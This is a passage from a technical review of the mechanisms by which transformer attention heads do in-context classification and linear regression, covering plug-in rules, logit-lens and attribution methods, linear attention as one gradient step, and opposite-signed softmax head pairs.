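where σ is the logistic function. They give each coefficient in terms of the class means and the head's matrices. If the means are k + μ and k − μ, as in Task A, then w is the same for every problem, r and s depend on μ, and k enters only through b, as its dot product with a fixed part of the value matrix.

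Gabet and colleagues also prove that a single head can represent the optimal linear rule exactly. In that result the pair of classes is fixed, so training can store the threshold in the weights. Task A has a new pair for every problem. When they turn to removing noise from samples, Gabet and colleagues note that the optimal formula contains an offset of minus half the squared length of each class mean, scaled by the covariance, and that standard dot-product attention cannot encode it. For Task A the offsets of the two classes differ by

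−½‖k + μ‖² + ½‖k − μ‖² = −2μ·k,

which is the missing threshold.

Other theoretical work avoids this difficulty by assumption. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that a single attention layer learns to classify such data if the class means have equal length after scaling by the covariance, which makes the threshold zero. In Task A the squared lengths differ by 4μ·k, which has a standard deviation of 12. When Shen and colleagues trained models on means of unequal length, a one-layer model lost more accuracy than a three-layer one.

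The argument's one gap is its assumption that the query attends only to the examples. In a standard encoder, the query also attends to its own position, and the share of attention that goes there depends on where the query lies relative to the examples. Four heads could use this dependence to correct for the shift in a few of the 16 directions. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), a study of multi-layer transformers that classify in context, prevents this with a mask that gives the query's position zero attention.

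### Two ways to supply the product

An MLP can multiply its inputs. Suppose one first-layer head attends to the examples of class 1 and averages their features, while another does the same for class 0. The query's position then holds x_q, m̂₁ and m̂₀, and the MLP must compute a sum of 16 products from them. Each product ab equals [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4, so the MLP only needs to compute squares and add them with the right signs and weights.

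The hidden units in Chaudhry and Gadkari's network apply the function GELU(t) = tΦ(t). Two of them with opposite inputs give

GELU(t) + GELU(−t) = t(2Φ(t) − 1) ≈ 0.8t²

for small t. Each square therefore takes two units, each product four, and all 16 products 64 of the 512 available. For large t the same pair grows like |t| instead of t², so the multiplication goes wrong on inputs much bigger than those in training. This may be one reason why the network fails on shifts three times the usual size. Normalisation may be another, since scaling every vector to a standard size shrinks the difference between the classes relative to a bigger shift.

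Two attention layers can also compute a multiple of the whole plug-in score, μ̂·(x_q − k̂). One head in the first layer attends equally to all the examples and adds the negative of their average features, −k̂, to the residual stream, which changes the query's features from x_q to x_q − k̂. A head in the second layer then compares this centred query with the examples and averages their labels to give the score. In the four-example problem, the average was (3.5, 2), so centring moves the query at (3, 4) to (−0.5, 2), and the weights (3, 2) give it the correct margin of 2.5. The query at (2, 1), which a single head had misclassified, moves to (−1.5, −1) and gets its correct margin of −6.5.

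The first-layer heads do not add up to a decision in either design. The second design needs its averaging head, but that head votes for neither class, because k̂ alone carries no information about which cloud is which. In the first design, the heads supply the inputs from which the MLP computes the decision. Chaudhry and Gadkari hypothesize that the heads' partial statistics are "linearly aggregated to form the decision boundary immediately". Taken literally, that cannot be how a network with 78.3 per cent accuracy works.

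They can reasonably reply that their logit-lens reading comes after the whole first layer, including the MLP, and that they also describe this layer as calculating summary statistics that the network then refines into a decision. In this looser version of the account, heads still compute partial statistics in parallel, and the first layer may still finish the computation. But this version no longer includes the claim that adding these statistics in the residual stream is enough to combine them.

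First-layer heads could also vote with μ·x_q and leave a later component to add −μ·k. The size of the logit-lens correlation would help distinguish these versions. An uncentred vote correlates with the true LLR at 0.43 if the heads use the true μ, and at about 0.35 if they estimate it from 32 examples. A complete plug-in score correlates at 0.88. Chaudhry and Gadkari call the correlation after the first layer "partial but decisive". A correlation of about 0.4 would count against their reading of it, while one close to 0.88 would mean that the first layer had already centred the vote.

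### Averaging by similarity with a very wide kernel

The common shift swamps the dot products in the kernel smoother that Chaudhry and Gadkari rejected. A smoother based on distance does not have this problem. Let the weights be proportional to

exp(−‖x_q − xᵢ‖²/(2h²)),

where h sets the width of the kernel. Moving the query and all the examples together leaves every distance unchanged, so the shift drops out without any explicit centring.

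Now make h very large. The scores become small and the approximation from the start applies: the weighted average of the labels is the plain average plus a covariance between labels and scores. With equal class sizes, its sign depends on which class has the smaller mean squared distance from the query. The mean squared distance from a point to a set of examples is the squared distance to their average plus the spread of the examples around that average. If V₁ and V₀ are the two spreads, the difference between the mean squared distances, divided by four, is

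μ̂·(x_q − k̂) + (V₀ − V₁)/4.

The first term is the plug-in score. The second is the same for every query in a problem, and it is noise because the true spreads are equal. Each sample spread has a variance of 2 × 16 × 15/16² = 1.875, so the second term has a variance of 3.75/16 = 0.234. Adding this to the earlier 1.547 gives a total variance of 1.781 and an accuracy of Φ(1/√1.781) = Φ(0.75), or 77 per cent. A very wide distance kernel is therefore a linear rule, and it is nearly as accurate as the plug-in rule.

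| Rule for Task A | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with the true LLR |
|---|---|---|
| LLR with true μ and k | 84 | 1 |
| Plug-in rule from 32 examples | 79 | 0.88 |
| Chaudhry and Gadkari's network (measured) | 78.3 | 0.86 |
| Very wide distance kernel | 77 | 0.84 |
| Uncentred rule with true μ | 62 | 0.43 |

The 77 per cent figure depends on how the smoother handles unequal classes. Each example's label in Task A is a coin flip, so the classes split 16 to 16 in only about 14 per cent of problems. In the others, the plain average of the labels outweighs the small covariance, and the kernel picks the larger class. To avoid this, the smoother has to subtract the plain average or treat the classes separately. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* reports that its transformers learn a related correction. With K classes, they subtract 1/K from each entry of the label vector, which removes the constant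 part of the labels but not a chance imbalance between the classes.

The keys must also include the squared length of each example, because distance depends on it. A first-layer head cannot get this from keys that are linear in the features. An MLP has to compute it first, so a smoother that uses distances would be in the second layer.

Chaudhry and Gadkari could answer that they ruled out only smoothing by raw similarity, which is true, and that a kernel this wide hardly counts as that kind of smoothing. It gives every example nearly the same weight, and the tiny differences between the weights add up to a comparison of class averages, which is what they mean by a statistical estimator. They could also point to Task B, because no single kernel of this type explains both tasks. The classes in Task B share a centre, so the examples of the narrower class are closer on average to almost any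 query. The wide kernel would pick that class nearly every time and score about 50 per cent.

But a separate network was trained for each task, and each could have learned a similarity measure suited to its own data. The network is about a point more accurate than the wide kernel, which slightly favours the plug-in rule. A fairer comparison would first fit the baseline's width, centring and label offset to the network's outputs.

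### What OV alignment leaves out

OV alignment ignores both the attention weights and the size of the vector a head writes. Suppose one head has a cosine of 0.9 with the output direction but writes a vector of length 0.01, while another has a cosine of 0.1 and writes a vector of length 5. Their contributions along the output direction are 0.009 and 0.5, so the poorly aligned head contributes over 50 times as much.

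The sign of the alignment is another problem. Chaudhry and Gadkari describe the first-layer alignment as strongly positive, with head 2 as an example, but their threshold is on the absolute value, |cos θ| > 0.7, so a cosine of −0.8 would also pass.

Direct logit attribution, a better-studied relative of this measurement, multiplies a component's actual output on a given input by the model's final output map. It therefore accounts for the size of the component's output, but it ignores everything between the component and the model's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the resulting errors by their severity for early heads. Ignoring the final normalisation's rescaling is the least severe. Ignoring later attention, which can reverse the sign of a head's total effect, is worse. Ignoring later MLPs is the most severe, because no linear measurement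 can capture what they do.

The normalisation error alone can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares direct logit attribution with each head's direct effect, which is the change in the output when the head's contribution is removed just before the final normalisation. The two differed by an average of 49 per cent of the direct effect in the original language model, but agreed in a version retrained to work without normalisation.

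Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a first-layer head whose apparent votes have almost no effect. In a four-layer language model, the head's output stays intact in the residual stream through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91 per cent of it. Direct logit attribution still credited the first-layer head with raising the logits of particular words, such as "bottom" after a phrase about the top of a cupboard. When Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text, the credit hardly changed, which showed that the head had not been using the phrase.

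The opposite error also occurs, when direct attribution misses heads that are essential to the answer. *InversionView* (2024) discusses such heads in GPT-2, whose output other heads use to determine where to attend. Direct attribution often shows nothing meaningful for them. A head that centres the query would be another example. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that, in transformers trained to find formulas for data, direct attribution consistently picked out more components than activation patching showed to be necessary.

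A general flaw in the method would not explain the alignment result, because Chaudhry and Gadkari measured both tasks in the same way and found much higher values in Task A. Their network also has only one later attention layer in which erasure could happen, and *InversionView* finds direct attribution broadly reliable for upper-layer heads in factual recall. The contrast between the tasks suggests that the first-layer heads write something different in Task A, but it does not establish that what they write is evidence or that the output uses it directly.

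### What the logit lens leaves out

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers because it reads them with a map trained for the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) measured a systematic bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers of the language models it studied, and found that the form of the internal representation drifts from layer to layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the unreliability in early layers as well established.

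The tuned lens corrects for drift by fitting a separate linear map, plus a constant, at each layer, but this does not fix everything. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which are directions taken from a model's activations on one task that make the model perform that task when a researcher adds them elsewhere. On naming the capital of a country, adding the vector to a Llama model gave 88 per cent accuracy, while both lenses ranked the right answer in their top ten in under 6 per cent of cases. Of all such gaps across tasks and models, 93 per cent remained under the tuned lens. So the near-zero reading in Task B is weak evidence that the first layer is not working on the decision. Conversely, information that a lens can decode need not play any causal part in the prediction, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses.

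These results come from language models with tens of thousands of possible outputs. Chaudhry and Gadkari's network has one output number and two layers, which leaves less room for drift. A clear early correlation in Task A would be hard to explain as an accident of the readout. It would show that something resembling the decision is present, but not which component produced it.

The layer labels add to the uncertainty. If "layer 0" in the lens results is the input embedding, then "layer 1" is the state after the heads labeled "layer 0" in the alignment results, and the two results for Task A are consistent. But that state also includes the first MLP's output, and the first MLP is one place the missing product could arise. A reading taken between the first attention step and the first MLP would separate the heads' contribution from the MLP's.

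### Tests that would decide between the accounts

Janiak and colleagues' experiment is a good model for a causal test. They subtracted the first-layer head's output from the input the erasing heads used to compute their values, and made no other change to the residual stream. After the third layer's attention, 91 per cent of the first-layer head's output remained in the stream, compared with 12 per cent normally, which showed that the erasing heads were reacting to that output.

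A researcher could test the routes of each first-layer head in the Task A network separately in the same way. One run would remove the head's contribution from the direct path to the output but leave it in the inputs to the MLPs and the second-layer heads. Another would keep the direct path and remove the contribution from the inputs to those later components. The voting account predicts that the first removal causes most of the loss in performance, and the two-layer centring design predicts the opposite. If only the route through the first MLP matters, that MLP is forming the product.

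The researcher should replace a head's output with its average, or with its output on another problem, rather than with zero. They should keep the normalisation factors at their values from the intact run, because otherwise cutting one path will rescale the others. They should also cut the heads in pairs and all together, in case their evidence overlaps.

Activation patching could then identify what each head carries. This would involve keeping the query fixed, changing either μ or k in the examples, and copying one head's output at the query's position from the changed run into the original. Swapping all the labels reverses μ without changing k, while adding the same vector to every example changes only k.

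| Change to the examples, with the query fixed | Effect on the correct LLR | Effect on an uncentred vote, 2μ·x_q |
|---|---|---|
| Swap all labels | Reverses its sign | Reverses its sign |
| Move all examples one unit along μ | Lowers it by 2 | None |
| Move all examples one unit at right angles to μ | None | None |

The second row matters most. If the first-layer heads together cast a complete vote, transferring all their outputs along the direct path should lower the LLR by about 2. If they carry only μ·x_q, this transfer should leave the LLR unchanged, and the drop should appear once the first MLP or the second layer receives the transferred outputs. A head that responds to a shift in every direction, but not to swapped labels, is computing the midpoint. Moves of one unit are small compared with the usual shifts, so the inputs would still resemble the training data.

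## Linear attention that classifies by class averages

Researchers can write down the full decision rule of a model simpler than the Task A network and prove how training affects it. The model has one attention layer, no MLP and no softmax. Its two classes usually lie symmetrically about the origin, so the correct threshold is zero and there is no unknown common shift as in Task A.

### The one-layer predictor

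Linear attention leaves out the softmax and weights each example by its raw score divided by the number of examples, N. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

Theorists usually give each example the vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), with the label (+1 or −1) in a coordinate of its own, and give the query the vector (x_q, 0). Let the QK circuit compare only the features, through a matrix W, so that example i has the score x_q·Wxᵢ. Let the OV circuit copy only the label. The head then adds to the query's label coordinate

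(1/N) Σ (x_q·Wxᵢ) yᵢ = x_q·W [(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ].

The two sides are equal because each score is linear in xᵢ, which lets us take x_q and W out of the sum. A softmax would block this step. The bracket is a label-weighted average of the examples, and with half the examples in each class it equals

½(m̂₁ − m̂₀),

half the difference between the class averages. The head has computed the weights of a linear rule and applied them to the query in the same operation.

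We can compute this for the four examples from the start, centred on their midpoint. The centred query is at (−0.5, 2), and we set W to the identity matrix.

| Centred example | Label | Score | Score × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | +1 | 1.75 | +1.75 |
| (2.5, 1) | +1 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| (−2.5, 0) | −1 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| (−0.5, −2) | −1 | −3.75 | +3.75 |

The last column sums to 5, and dividing by four gives 1.25. The label-weighted average is (1.5, 1), and its dot product with the query is also 1.25. Doubling W doubles this to 2.5, the LLR found earlier.

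The largest contribution to class 1 comes from an example of class 0. That example points away from the query, so its weight is negative, and multiplying this weight by the negative label gives a positive contribution to class 1. A softmax head could only give this example a weight close to zero.

### The same formula as one step of gradient descent

Suppose we fit a linear model w·x to the examples by least squares, starting from w = 0. The loss is

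L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²,

and its gradient is −(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 every prediction is zero, so each error equals the label itself. One step of size η therefore gives

w = η (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

This is the head's rule with W = ηI, where I is the identity matrix. In the example, a step of size 2 gives w = (3, 2), the difference of the class means. The class-average rule and one gradient step are the same computation. The step takes place in the head's output, and the transformer's own weights do not change.

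Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, point out that a gradient step on logistic loss gives the same rule, because the gradient at zero has the same direction and is half as long. They describe a general W as a learned preconditioner, a matrix that stretches or rotates the step before the model uses it. They also note that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett earlier found a predictor of this type in models trained on linear regression, with W equal to the inverse of the features' covariance matrix.

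The two names no longer describe the same algorithm once it takes a second step. At that step the errors differ from the labels, so the examples have unequal weights and the result is no longer a difference of class averages. Work on multi-layer regression covers algorithms with several steps.

### What training finds when tasks share a covariance

The formula does not specify W, but in 2024 two groups proved which W training would produce for Gaussian classes. Shen and colleagues assumed that the classes are equally common and that a single covariance matrix Λ describes the shape of both classes in every task. For each task, they drew one class mean from a standard Gaussian and obtained the other by a random rotation, adjusted for Λ, that keeps the threshold at zero.

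With infinitely many training tasks, the loss is strictly convex in W and has a single minimum. Shen and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to it at a linear rate, so the distance from the minimum shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The minimum is close to 2Λ⁻¹, and the difference falls in proportion to 1/N. The optimal rule requires 2Λ⁻¹ because the LLR here is (m₁ − m₀)·Λ⁻¹x_q and the label-weighted average gives half of m₁ − m₀.

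Training thus stores the shape of the clouds, their covariance, in the weights, and the examples in the input supply the class means. Shen and colleagues compare the result with linear discriminant analysis, the standard plug-in rule for Gaussian classes, which has to estimate both the covariance and the means from the examples. In an experiment with three classes, the trained transformers did much better than discriminant analysis when there were few examples, but discriminant analysis caught up as the number of examples grew. The transformers included a single linear-attention layer with all its matrices trainable and a model with three softmax layers. Both softmax and linear models made smaller errors with longer inputs and larger errors with more classes.

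For a test input with M examples, the error bound is of order 1/N + 1/√M. More test examples shrink only the second term, because W remains adjusted to N, the length of the training inputs. For round clouds, however, this adjustment affects only the model's confidence. Rotating every task leaves the distribution of tasks unchanged, so the unique best W must be a multiple of the identity. Changing the size of a positive multiple does not move any query across the boundary.

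The proof also shows that the rule can fail when the classes have unequal frequencies. If class 1 has frequency p₁ and class 0 has frequency p₀, the label-weighted average tends to p₁m₁ − p₀m₀, which usually points in a different direction from m₁ − m₀. A softmax head with small scores avoids this error because it subtracts the examples' average before weighting them. This gives 2p₀p₁(m₁ − m₀), which points in the right direction at any class frequencies. The error also does not arise for the linear head on symmetric data, where the class means are μ and −μ, because its average is then μ at any frequencies.

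### Flipped labels

Frei and Vardi studied training on a finite number of tasks, each with means μ and −μ. When there are few tasks relative to the number of weights in W, some W classifies every training query correctly. Gradient descent on log loss then enlarges W without limit, while its direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest W that gives every training query a score of at least 1 on the correct side. They prove that this solution has roughly the trace and overall size of a multiple of the identity, so the trained head behaves much like a plain class average.

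The theorem requires the length of μ in training to be well above √d, where d is the number of features. Task A has 16 features, so the length would have to be well above 4, but it is only 1. At test time μ can be much shorter if there are enough examples. Some of the test examples' labels can also be flipped, as long as fewer than half are, even though the training labels were all correct.

The trained head can reproduce the wrong labels of its examples and still classify new items well, which Frei and Vardi call benign overfitting in context. Suppose, for instance, that W = I, there are 10,000 features, μ has length 20, and 2 of 10 examples have flipped labels.

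- For a new query from class 1, the eight correct examples and the two flipped ones leave a net signal of 6 × 400 = 2,400 in the sum of score times label. The noise has a standard deviation of about 340, so the answer is almost always right.
- If the query is one of the flipped examples, its dot product with itself is about 10,400, which counts for the wrong label. The other nine examples contribute only about 2,800 against it, so the head returns the wrong label.

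The self-match grows with the number of features, d, while the evidence from the other examples grows with the squared length of μ. With a fixed number of examples, both effects occur when the length of μ is between d^¼ and d^½, which here means between 10 and 100.

This robustness is consistent with the collapse that Chaudhry and Gadkari saw at 20 per cent label noise, because their networks were trained on the noisy labels. Frei and Vardi leave that case open. When training labels are noisy, there may be no W that satisfies every margin constraint, and any W that did would have fitted the incorrect labels.

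### Weaker signals, fewer examples and other data

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (Magen and Vardi, 2025) reduces the required training signal from order √d to roughly a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. It also lets the class means of all tasks lie in a shared k-dimensional subspace, which the model has to learn during training.

The benefit comes from reducing the noise in the class average. With W = I, means of length R and M examples, a class 1 query scores R² on average, with a noise variance of about R² + d/M. The d/M term comes from estimating μ in all d directions, and it stays below the squared signal, R⁴, only if M exceeds d/R⁴. A W that discards every direction outside the subspace replaces d with k. Magen and Vardi prove that training achieves this, so about k/R⁴ examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features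 and a ten-dimensional subspace, the requirement falls about a hundredfold. No learner given only the new task's examples can match that, and even one given the subspace would need on the order of k/R⁴ examples.

The class-average rule is not confined to Gaussian classes. Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, draw all points from one round Gaussian cloud and assign each label at random, with log-odds proportional to w·x for a hidden direction w. Their one-layer model again relies on a label-weighted average. They derive the distribution of its output when the number of examples grows in proportion to d and the number of training tasks in proportion to d². It has three ingredients:

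- the true log-odds multiplied by a constant, which determines whether the model's stated probabilities are too confident or too cautious;
- noise from estimating w from a limited number of examples, which shrinks as the test input gets longer;
- noise from irregularities in W, which shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

Without regularisation, W has a finite optimum only if there are enough training tasks. The threshold is about 2d² tasks when the labels carry no signal and should be higher when they do. Below this threshold, the training queries are separable, as in the regime that Frei and Vardi analysed. The formula closely matched fully trained linear attention, but softmax attention behaved similarly only in broad terms.

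### When the variances differ from task to task

Storing Λ⁻¹ in the weights works only if every task has the same covariance. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) relaxes this assumption. All tasks share a mean vector μ and a covariance Σ, but each new task applies a random rotation to both. The rotation changes the directions in which the data vary but not the amount of variance along them, so no fixed W can hold the right inverse for every task. Before rotation, the best direction is Σ⁻¹μ, which gives less weight to features with more variance. The network has to compute the rotated version of this direction from each task's examples.

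Take two features with variances 1 and 4, and let μ be (1, 1). The class averages give the direction (1, 1), which classifies 81 per cent of queries correctly. The best direction is Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 0.25), with 87 per cent. Multiplying μ by Σ gives (1, 4), and

(5/4)(1, 1) − (1/4)(1, 4) = (1, 0.25).

The network can therefore obtain Σ⁻¹μ without inverting a matrix, by combining μ with Σμ.

The Krylov dimension r is the number of linearly independent vectors in the sequence μ, Σμ, Σ²μ and so on. It equals the number of different variances along the directions in which μ has a component. Here r is 2, and it would still be 2 with a hundred features if they had only these two variances. If Σ is the identity, Σμ equals μ, so r is 1 and the class average already points in the best direction. The clouds in Task A are of this kind, so the second layer in that task is not needed to correct the direction.

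A linear-attention layer can multiply by Σ because it averages products of features. With many examples, the average of xᵢ(xᵢ·μ) is Σμ plus a multiple of μ. Two layers can use this as follows.

1. The first layer applies the class-average rule at every position, including the examples' own positions. It adds μ·x to each label coordinate, which then holds yᵢ + μ·xᵢ for an example and μ·x_q for the query.
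2. The second layer averages these changed labels times the features. The result is μ + (Σμ + 2μ) = (4, 7).
3. The second layer multiplies this by −1/8 and uses it to score the query. Its contribution to the weights is (−0.5, −0.875), and the total is (1, 1) + (−0.5, −0.875) = (0.5, 0.125), which has the direction of (1, 0.25).

For a query at the mean of class 1, the first layer contributes +2 and the second −1.375. The second layer therefore reduces support for the correct class on a typical query, yet it raises accuracy from 81 to 87 per cent. It cancels most of the first layer's evidence from the feature with the larger variance.

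Kumano proves that r layers are enough for a linear transformer to reach the best possible error as the number of examples grows. The proof mainly concerns adversarial training, in which an adversary moves each training query slightly to cause a mistake. This changes the best direction to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, but r layers are still enough. Here τ grows with the size of the permitted move and is zero when there is no adversary.

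The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an experiment with r = 10, a two-layer model was already close to the best error under attack. One reason may be that a layer can also change the feature vectors that the next layer receives. A second layer can then reach Σ³μ, while the simple scheme above reaches only Σμ.

### Representing a rule and learning it

Kumano's depth result concerns what a set of weights can represent. A second theorem describes the weights with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find. For gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, Kumano proves convergence only with two layers and r at most 2, when training changes only the last layer's query and key weights.

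The experiments suggest that training can do more than the theorems guarantee. Of the 100 features in Kumano's synthetic data, ten carry signal, each with a different variance. We calculate from the published settings that the plain class-average direction would classify about 82 per cent of queries correctly, and Σ⁻¹μ, which corrects for the variances, about 99.3 per cent. Ten-layer models trained without an adversary reached 98.7 per cent with 500 examples per task, so they must have made some such correction. They did so with only four trainable numbers per layer, in a form chosen to treat all directions alike.

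In their one-layer theorems, Shen and colleagues, Frei and Vardi, and Magen and Vardi all fix every attention weight except W at 0 or 1 before training, so the model computes a label-weighted average whatever W it learns. The proofs show that training finds a good W, but not that a network would learn to average if all its weights were trained.

The guarantees are weaker still with the softmax restored, even for the single head and fixed pair of classes that Gabet and colleagues study. Unless the two means are opposites, every point where the gradient is zero is either optimal or a saddle point from which the loss decreases in some direction. This does not prove that training converges, because the loss can approach its minimum while the weights grow without bound. Gabet and colleagues prove convergence only from starting points near certain optimal weights or, for balanced classes with opposite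 means, from a special set of initial weights.

Chaudhry and Gadkari's network differs from these models in several ways that matter for its first-layer heads:

- **Symmetry.** In Task A, a chance imbalance between the classes adds a multiple of the common shift to the label-weighted average. With 32 examples this error is typically about twice as long as μ.
- **Softmax.** In experiments on in-context regression with Gaussian inputs, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* found that linear attention consistently did better than softmax attention, with a gap that narrowed as inputs grew longer. An input of 32 examples is short.
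- **MLPs and normalisation.** None of the theorems covers normalisation or says how training would divide the work between attention and the MLPs.

Nor can one-layer theory say how several heads would share the task. If head h has the matrix W_h and writes with the multiplier c_h, the layer's total is

x_q·(Σ c_hW_h) [(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ].

The heads' contributions add up to the decision, as the voting account proposes. But the training loss depends only on the sum of the heads' matrices, so any set of matrices with the same sum produces the same output, even if some heads counteract others. Softmax largely removes this freedom, because the exponential of a sum of scores is not the sum of their exponentials.

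## Pairs of softmax heads with opposite signs

With the softmax restored, trained heads have much less freedom in how they divide a linear computation. For in-context linear regression, where the label is a number instead of a class, He and colleagues trained one-layer softmax models with one to four heads. Whenever a model had at least two heads, some ended up with positive weights and others with negative weights that balanced them. The models have no MLP or normalisation, so the attention weights determine the whole output, and we can read the computation from them without a logit lens.

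### What training produces

For each problem, the program draws a coefficient vector β from a Gaussian. Each example has Gaussian features x and the label y = β·x plus noise. The main experiments use 5 features, 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.1. The model is trained with squared error to predict the query's label. A mask stops the query from attending to itself.

The theorems on linear attention fixed most weights in advance. He and colleagues instead trained every matrix from a random start, for 500,000 steps of 256 problems each. Two regularities appeared early in training and persisted. The QK circuit became a multiple γ of the identity matrix, so that example i has the score γ xᵢ·x_q. The OV circuit copied only the label, multiplied by a number c. Each head thus reduces to two numbers, and its contribution is

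c Σ aᵢyᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(γ xᵢ·x_q).

| Model | Head | Score multiplier γ | Output multiplier c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | Only head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | Positive | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| Two heads | Negative | −0.13 | −3.5 |

In every head, γ and c have the same sign. In models with several heads, the active heads have γ of nearly the same magnitude, and their output multipliers add up to about zero. A four-head model had one positive head, two negative heads that split the −3.5, and a fourth head whose weights had shrunk to almost zero. It made the same predictions as the two-head model. Softmax therefore fixes the signs and the size of the scores, but heads of the same sign can still split their output in any proportion.

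### Why the pair works

The positive head gives more weight to examples that resemble the query, and the negative head gives more weight to those that do not. For small γ, the approximation from the start of the report gives their two averages as

ȳ + γC and ȳ − γC, where C = (1/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)·x_q.

Here ȳ is the plain average of the labels. The heads multiply their averages by c and −c, so the total is

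c(ȳ + γC) − c(ȳ − γC) = 2cγC.

Subtracting one head's average from the other's cancels the average label and leaves a leading term that is linear in the query. Reversing the sign of γ turns one head's average into the other's, so the subtraction also cancels every even power of γ. The first error in the difference is therefore of order γ³, compared with γ² for a single head.

Take four examples that follow the rule y = x₁ + 2x₂ exactly, with γ = 0.1 and c = 10. The query is at (1, 0), so the correct answer is 1.

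| Example | Label | Dot product with query | Weight in positive head | Weight in negative head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.276 | 0.226 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.276 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

The positive head's average label is 3.05 and the negative head's is 2.95. Their contributions are +30.5 and −29.5, which add up to 1.0. (The value of c suits these examples, whose centred features have a variance of one half in each direction.)

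The positive head contributes 30 + 0.5 and the negative head contributes −30 + 0.5. The constants 30 and −30 cancel when the contributions are added, and each head supplies half of the answer. Because the negative head reverses both the scores and the labels, it forwards evidence in the sense defined earlier and suppresses only the average label.

He and colleagues call the result debiased gradient descent. It is the single gradient step that linear attention also computes, except that the examples' features are centred first. "Debiased" refers to this centring. The step size is 2cγ, which comes to 0.887 for the trained weights. Their theory gives an optimum of

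1 / (1 + (1 + σ²)d/N) = 0.879

for d = 5 features, N = 40 examples and noise variance σ² = 0.1. The optimum is below 1 because the estimate of β is noisy, and shrinking a noisy estimate reduces its squared error.

The exponential matters only through its slope near zero. He et al. replaced it with 1 + tanh(s) and with several linear and squared functions of the score, while still dividing by the sum. Pairs of heads with opposite signs appeared each time. The individual multipliers varied considerably, but the step size stayed between 0.88 and 1.02.

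### How training arrives at opposite signs

To explain the pattern, He and colleagues derived an approximate loss that depends only on the heads' values of γ and c. When both are small, the leading terms of its gradient push γ and c in each head towards the same sign, because a head whose two multipliers have opposite signs predicts a slope with the wrong sign. They also push the sum of the output multipliers towards zero, because any other sum adds a multiple of the average label to the prediction, and that average is mostly noise. Smaller terms later make the heads' values of γ equal in size.

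The score multipliers rise at first and then fall, while the output multipliers keep growing. Under the approximate loss, the best pair lies at the limit where γ goes to zero and c goes to infinity, with their product fixed. Training stops short of this limit because the loss hardly changes as the pair approaches it. The exact value of γ therefore depends on details such as the learning rate and has little meaning of its own.

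### What a second head gains

A single head cannot cancel the average label ȳ, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.17 when there are 40 examples. To produce the pair's slope at γ = 0.13, one head would need an output multiplier of 7. This would turn the variation in ȳ into an error of about 1.2, which is larger than the true answers' standard deviation of 1.

Training avoids this with larger scores, which allow a smaller output multiplier, but the head then uses fewer of the examples. For a typical query at γ = 0.52, the highest-scoring example gets about 12 times the weight of an average-scoring one, compared with less than twice in the pair's positive head. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* had already derived an optimal γ of 1/√d for one head, which is 0.45 here.

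He and colleagues therefore describe the single head as a kernel smoother, and the pair as a method that uses the linear form of the problem. The two differ less when there are many Gaussian examples, because even a single head with large scores then approaches a linear function of the query. So one head can also learn the linear rule, but it needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

The earlier result by Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, agrees with this. They proved that, for labels without noise, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N with either one head or two, but with a smaller constant for two. They explain that the difference between two heads can give an example negative weight, which one softmax head cannot do.

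Cui and colleagues analysed pairs in which one head's output is twice as large as the other's and has the opposite sign. We can quantify the gain by minimising their formulas for five features and adding the balanced pair that He and colleagues found.

| Model, five features, no noise | Squared error for large N |
|---|---|
| Best single head | about 19/N |
| Best pair with outputs in the ratio 2 to −1 | about 8/N |
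| Balanced pair with very small scores | 6/N |

In the best unbalanced pair, the second head also has a negative score multiplier, so it gives more weight to dissimilar examples. Because the pair's output multipliers do not add to zero, part of the average label remains.

Cui et al. showed that a second head helps and why negative weights are useful. They also observed that using more than two heads brings no further gain. Their proofs assume the form of the matrices and infinitely many training problems. He et al. later found that ordinary training produces equal scores and cancelling outputs, identified the resulting algorithm as a gradient step, and explained how the weights develop.

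Their experiments also show the gain with noisy labels, where the one-head model had a higher error than the models with several heads. The error curves of the multi-head models coincided. Under their approximate loss formula, the error above the noise is 0.27 for the best single head and 0.12 for the best pair. The formula slightly underestimates the error, since an exact calculation for one debiased step with 40 examples gives 0.14.

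### How close the pair comes to the best predictor

He and colleagues' main theorem has three parts. The first is that a pair can approximate any debiased gradient step. For a fixed step size, enough examples and γ below roughly 1/√d, the pair's prediction differs from the gradient step's by at most order γd, apart from logarithmic factors and the noise level. The difference vanishes as γ goes to zero.

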